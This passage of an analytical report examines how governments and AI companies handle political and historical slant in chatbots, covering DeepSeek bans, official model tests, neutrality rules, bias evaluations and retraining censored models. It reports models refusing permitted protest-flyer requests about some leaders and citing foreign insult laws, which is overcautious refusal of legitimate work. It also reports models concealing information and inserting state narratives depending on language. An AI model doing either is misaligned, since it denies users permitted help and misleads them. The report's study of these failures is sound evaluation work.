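On 31 January 2025, the day Onodera raised the Senkaku answer in the Diet, Taiwan restricted DeepSeek in government agencies and critical infrastructure, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Affairs adopted order blocking use of DeepSeek products*. The legal basis is 2019 rules on products that endanger national cybersecurity, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*. The rules also cover public schools and state-owned companies. The ministry said it was concerned that a Chinese product might send official information across the border.

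Taiwan's premier, Cho Jung-tai, soon turned this guidance into a ban on DeepSeek. Digital Watch's *Authorities in Taiwan block DeepSeek AI over data and censorship risks* reports that officials this time also mentioned possible censorship. Taiwan is therefore one of the few governments to cite the chatbot's content.

Australia banned DeepSeek from government systems, and South Korean ministries, NASA and the US Navy blocked it, according to Fortune (2025). Texas banned it on state devices, citing concerns about data collection and infiltration of critical infrastructure (OECD's *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns*). Italy's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 how it handled personal data, and ordered a nationwide block two days later. South Korea's regulator halted new downloads in February and let them resume in April, after DeepSeek changed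 its privacy terms.

Bans on DeepSeek in public institutions are easy to impose, but they do little to address the problem of contested history. A teacher at a Taiwanese public school can't use DeepSeek to prepare a lesson on the civil war, but the pupils can still ask it about the war at home. The bans also single out one brand, so they miss other products built on Chinese models. An official in Tokyo who uses the Japanese company Abeja's model, for example, gets answers from a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

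When Ishiba answered Onodera, Japan had announced no restriction and was instead preparing a law on AI, Kyodo reported. The Diet passed the law in May 2025. It promotes research and asks companies to cooperate with the government, but it sets no penalties and no standard for answers about history.

### Official tests of foreign models

Governments can also test foreign models and publish the results. According to CAISI, the US testing centre, the White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and assess "malign foreign influence" from their use. Its results for DeepSeek and Kimi are useful because they report each language separately. CAISI also tracked downloads. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth of the downloads DeepSeek R1 had at the same point, so its 26% agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese affected fewer users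 than it would have with R1's downloads.

CAISI checks for the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and uses American models as the reference, so it can't detect an American slant. It has also stopped reporting the score for some new models. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, covers capability and cost, although Waight and colleagues ranked that model the most favourable to China of the nine they compared.

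Estonia's foreign intelligence service tested DeepSeek for its 2026 security report. It concluded that on Estonian security the model "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda into its answers", according to Sarah Cook, writing for the think tank CEPA. Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* adds that the answers became more evasive as the questions moved closer to the present. DeepSeek may therefore have been more open about the distant past than about current policy.

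The same article describes an audit in which the non-profit Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points. An agency that tested a Chinese model only for Chinese narratives would have missed this.

Testing is mainly useful to the companies and ministries that choose which model to build on. It doesn't change any answers by itself, and few people who ask a chatbot about a war will have read an intelligence service's report. A published set of questions would be more useful to those companies and ministries than a headline figure, because they could rerun the questions after adapting the model.

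### National models

Taiwan's government began developing its own model, TAIDE, in 2023. After the DeepSeek ban, the digital minister spoke of alternative AI services, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *DeepSeek Security Risks Raise CCP Surveillance Concerns*. In August 2025, South Korea chose five teams to develop models with state support, and Japan's economy ministry subsidises domestic developers.

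Chinese text online comes overwhelmingly from the mainland, and the training experiment by Waight and colleagues suggests that it also influences chatbots' answers in traditional characters, which Taiwan uses. Developers who add Taiwanese newspapers, textbooks and laws to the training data address that influence directly.

How well a national model avoids foreign slant depends on the model it is built from. TAIDE's first public versions used Meta's Llama as their base, so they inherited whatever slant Llama had learned from English text. Abeja started from Qwen, and its model sometimes repeated China's claim to the Senkaku Islands. The alternative, training a large model from scratch, costs far more.

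A more basic criticism is that a government that pays for a model, chooses its documents and sets its tests may only be replacing a foreign state's account of the past with its own. This can happen, as when the Emirati model built on Qwen gives evasive answers in Arabic about Emirati-run prisons. The home government's account may also be more dangerous than the foreign one, because readers at home are already inclined to believe it, just as the people Russian television persuaded in Ukraine were those who already leaned towards Russia.

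Supporters of national models reply that no neutral alternative exists. Citizens without a national model will use an American or Chinese one, and they have no vote over its developer or the government behind it. Domestic courts, newspapers and voters can hold the developer of a national model to account, and the model adds a choice without removing any. This argument is fairly good for Taiwan or South Korea, where historians and opposition politicians could publicly attack a slanted answer. It fails in a country that censors its press and blocks foreign chatbots, because the national model's account of history is the only one left.

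The question has had limited practical importance so far. ChatGPT was the most widely used system in 2025, even in Japan and France, and it is easier for a ministry to fund a model than to get people to use it.

### Washington's rules for the models it buys

The US government regulates the answers of language models that its agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), implements President Trump's July 2025 order and sets two principles for these models. Under "truth-seeking", they must prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asked for them or can readily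 see them.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to write the principles into their contracting policies. The Department of Energy (2026) did so in a letter that May. According to Digital Policy Alert, the memo is in force and will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

A seller must at least give the agency its acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the model works, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may ask for more, including the standing instructions, the filters and the results of bias tests, in several languages if necessary. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

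In one of the optional questions, an agency may ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with regulations from any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". The answer would reveal changes made to comply with Chinese regulations but not those made to comply with U.S. federal ones.

The rule also has gaps where Chinese influence is most likely to enter. Agencies don't have to apply it to models they get free under an open-source licence, which is how most people get Qwen or DeepSeek. OMB does tell agencies to check such models before use. The rule also exempts national security systems.

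The memo applies only to federal purchases, but companies tend to sell much the same model everywhere. Fortune reported that Anthropic publicised its political neutrality in November 2025, just as the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The timing alone doesn't show a link, and the company had other reasons to want a neutral product. The memo does give one government financial leverage over how models describe the past, and it doesn't define historical accuracy or name anyone to settle disputes about it. If an official objected to an accurate answer about the 1953 coup in Iran, the seller would have to change the answer or risk losing the contract.

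### European law and Russian sources

The European Union has no rule about what a chatbot must say about history. Three of its laws come close, from different directions.

| Law | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions: Regulation 833/2014, Article 2f | Nobody may broadcast the content of listed Russian outlets, or "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to" its broadcast, including online | March 2022 |
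| Digital Services Act: Regulation 2022/2065, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines must assess and reduce risks to civic debate, elections and public security | February 2024 in full |
| AI Act: Regulation 2024/1689, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content | August 2025 for new models |

Of the existing measures, the EU's sanctions on Russian state media apply most closely to chatbots' retrieval of sources. Legislators wrote them for cable companies, internet providers and video platforms, so a chatbot that paraphrases RT is a new case. A court could treat the paraphrase as contributing to a broadcast, or as similar to a newspaper reporting RT's claims. ISD's audit found Russian state sources in chatbots' answers despite the ban.

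Even strict enforcement would not cover the Azerbaijani site that reposted RT's article, or the Russian foreign ministry, which is not a broadcaster. A chatbot barred from using RT's content also could not easily show a user what RT claimed and why it was false.

The Digital Services Act covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU once the European Commission has designated them. Google Search and Bing were designated in 2023, so the Act also covers the AI summaries above their results. This coverage is incidental but useful, because NPR found that these summaries were worse than chatbots at debunking false stories. A stand-alone chatbot has the same duties only if the Commission designates it. Even then, a false story about Ukraine during an election fits the risks listed in the Act much better than a softened answer about 1937 does.

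The training-data summaries required by the AI Act could help researchers who now have to guess what text models were trained on. Developers who fill in the Commission's template name the websites from which they collected the most text. But Waight and colleagues found most copies of Chinese state-coordinated text on other kinds of site, such as the machine manufacturer's, which would not raise suspicion in a list. Outsiders could learn far more by searching the training text for copied passages, though developers would resist allowing this for commercial and legal reasons.

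### Companies' rules for disputed topics

OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, has the most detailed public rules. It bars models from steering users, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" (OpenAI, 2025). It also treats refusing to discuss a divisive event as taking a side, because silence favours the status quo.

OpenAI illustrates its rule with a question about the story of Tiananmen Square. The good answer describes the 1989 protests and massacre and adds that China censors the subject. The two bad answers are a plain refusal and a pleasant description of the square, its monuments and its parades that contains no false statements but leaves out the killings. Favourability scores and fact-checks tend to miss this kind of omission, so it is encouraging that OpenAI's rule explicitly covers it.

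According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Loaded questions such as "Why did NATO start the war in Ukraine?" contain such premises.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models don't yet fully follow rules of this kind, partly because training can teach unintended behaviour. It also promises never to use ChatGPT's standing instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity. Outsiders can't fully check that promise, but a leaked instruction could show that OpenAI had broken it.

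OpenAI has also committed to limits on how it adapts ChatGPT for governments that want their own version. Localisation may change the language or tone, but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented", according to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). If a law forces an omission, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected answer what kind of information is missing and why. This would be a large improvement on DeepSeek's vanishing answers, because users would know what had been left out and the reason. The first pilot, for students in Estonia, incorporates the national curriculum, so history lessons could soon test the commitment.

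The commitment covers only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. Other businesses that build on its models have wide freedom to give the models a point of view, and their users may not know about it.

### What the neutrality tests measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish tests of political bias, and neither test says much about contested history abroad.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five versions each, from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another OpenAI model scores the answers for faults such as one-sided coverage, personal opinions and unjustified refusals. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than its predecessors. The topics come from American party platforms and cultural debates, the detailed results are for American English, and the test leaves out web search.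 OpenAI mentions early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, but gives no figures by language.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If about 3.3% are political, as in the WildChat conversations that Zu classified, the upper limit becomes roughly 0.3% of political responses. OpenAI's sample can't show whether the few answers about Nanjing or Crimea were among the biased ones.

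Anthropic gives its models pairs of requests, one from the left and one from the right, and checks whether both get equally serious treatment. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the test covers American politics in single exchanges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% in late 2025. By April 2026, Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, according to Anthropic. The company has published the questions and asked three outside organisations to review how its models handle political speech.

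Scores in the mid-nineties make it hard to tell models apart, and a model with such a score could still be heavily slanted elsewhere. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten models on requests to criticise leaders in ten countries. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that the models refused an average of 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries.

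Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested protest flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about the Thai and Cambodian kings, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal law or bans on insulting the monarchy, although the testers were in Australia, where those laws don't apply. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused no requests, so developers can avoid these refusals.

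The Board tested requests for political material, using a small sample of five flyers per leader. But a test limited to American politicians would have shown no problems with Claude Sonnet 4's flyers.

### Consistency across languages

Companies have published less about whether their models give the same account in every language. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude behaves somewhat differently in different languages, and has compared the values it expresses in 20 of them, using scales such as warmth against rigour and depth against brevity. These scales would not show whether an answer about the Great Leap Forward is more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in other languages.

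*Model Audit*, part of Waight and colleagues' companion site, compares models' answers in English and Chinese. Developers could run the same comparison before every release, asking about events instead of leaders. They would also have to read some of the answers, because a model that gave the same slanted account in both languages would get a perfect score.

### Filters and labels

Developers could filter state media out of the training data or the search results, or label it for readers. But blocking known Chinese government and news sites would miss most copies of their text in the training data, and excluding Russian state-aligned sites from Claude's searches made little difference in GDI's small test. Filtering by wording would catch more copies, but it would also remove newspaper articles that quote an official statement to challenge it.

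Labels tell users where information comes from without removing it. A user who sees that a sentence about a disputed border comes from a foreign ministry can discount it or take it as a fair statement of that ministry's position. Labels based on web addresses fail for reposted articles, and because users rarely open links, the label would have to appear in the answer itself. It is also uncertain whether labels would help, since Americans who thought a chatbot was Chinese found it just as persuasive.

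### Retraining a censored model

Anyone who can download a model can try to retrain it to remove censorship. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1. Working with experts, the company listed about 300 topics that China censors, collected some 40,000 questions on them in several languages, and trained the model on factual answers. In the company's own tests, the new version rarely evaded sensitive questions or sanitised its answers, and its scores in mathematics and reasoning hardly changed.

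Retraining an existing model acts directly on restrictions in its weights, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a new model. But it works from a list of topics, so a topic that nobody thought to list may keep its old answer. NurAI's answers about Taiwan suggest that retraining can also cover up an answer without removing it. Someone also has to write the new answers, and an American company correcting a Chinese model has its own blind spots.

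Another approach is distillation, in which developers train a new model on an existing model's output. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment in which CTGT, an American AI company, trained a model, mainly for financial work, on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT then compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that did not mention it. DeepSeek answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that the evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

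Earlier researchers had found that DeepSeek-R1's censorship passed to smaller models trained on its output, but CTGT found that it did not. Both results may be right, because a model trained on answers about option pricing has few evasive answers to copy, while a broad sample of DeepSeek's output contains many. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish the cause, so a company would be wise to run its own tests.

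### Two questions that need different answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot who owns the Senkaku Islands and whether the Nanjing Massacre happened. A cautious developer might want the chatbot to answer both questions the same way, by setting out what each side believes and letting the user decide.

A chatbot can explain the dispute over the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands without taking a side by describing each country's claim. Japan maintains that it lawfully incorporated unoccupied islands in 1895, while China maintains that they were already Chinese and that Japan took them during a war. The chatbot can add that Japan administers the islands today and that Taiwan also claims them.

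The same two-sided format is misleading on Nanjing. An answer could report that China accuses the Japanese army of a massacre and that some Japanese writers deny it. Both statements are true, but together they suggest that historians don't know whether it happened. Even Japan's foreign ministry accepts that the army killed a large number of non-combatants, so the answer would treat the denial as more credible than the Japanese government does.

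Estimates of the number killed in the Nanjing Massacre vary widely. China's official figure is 300,000, the Tokyo war crimes tribunal put it above 200,000, and some Japanese historians estimate tens of thousands. An accurate chatbot answer gives this range after first stating plainly that the massacre took place. Chatbots therefore need to state some claims as fact and give a range of estimates for others, sometimes within one paragraph.

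In its published rules, OpenAI tells its models to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and its evidence, and to avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. But acceptance and evidence can conflict. Hardly anyone who writes in Chinese on the mainland disputes China's claim to the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands, so a model that judged acceptance by its Chinese training text might leave out Japan's claim. A government can also make its view look widely accepted by publishing a great deal and censoring its critics. Evidence is harder to fake, but it can't settle who owns the islands.

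Tests of even-handedness have the same difficulty. Anthropic explains that a model would score poorly if it defended one position at length and gave the opposing one a single sentence. An answer like that about the islands should score poorly. But a model that set out the evidence for the Nanjing massacre and dealt with the denials in one sentence would have answered well, and it would still score poorly on a paired test applied unchanged to history. OpenAI avoids this by counting lopsided coverage as bias only where several "legitimate" viewpoints exist, but someone has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate before the test begins.

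The governments are fighting over which historical claims are treated as settled and which as open to debate. Japan would prefer its sovereignty over the Senkaku Islands to be treated as settled, while people who deny the massacre want it treated as debatable. If a company classifies such claims privately, it takes over work that historians and diplomats do in public, and its choices reach more people than theirs. It could at least publish its classification of each claim in the best-known cases and invite historians from the countries concerned to object.
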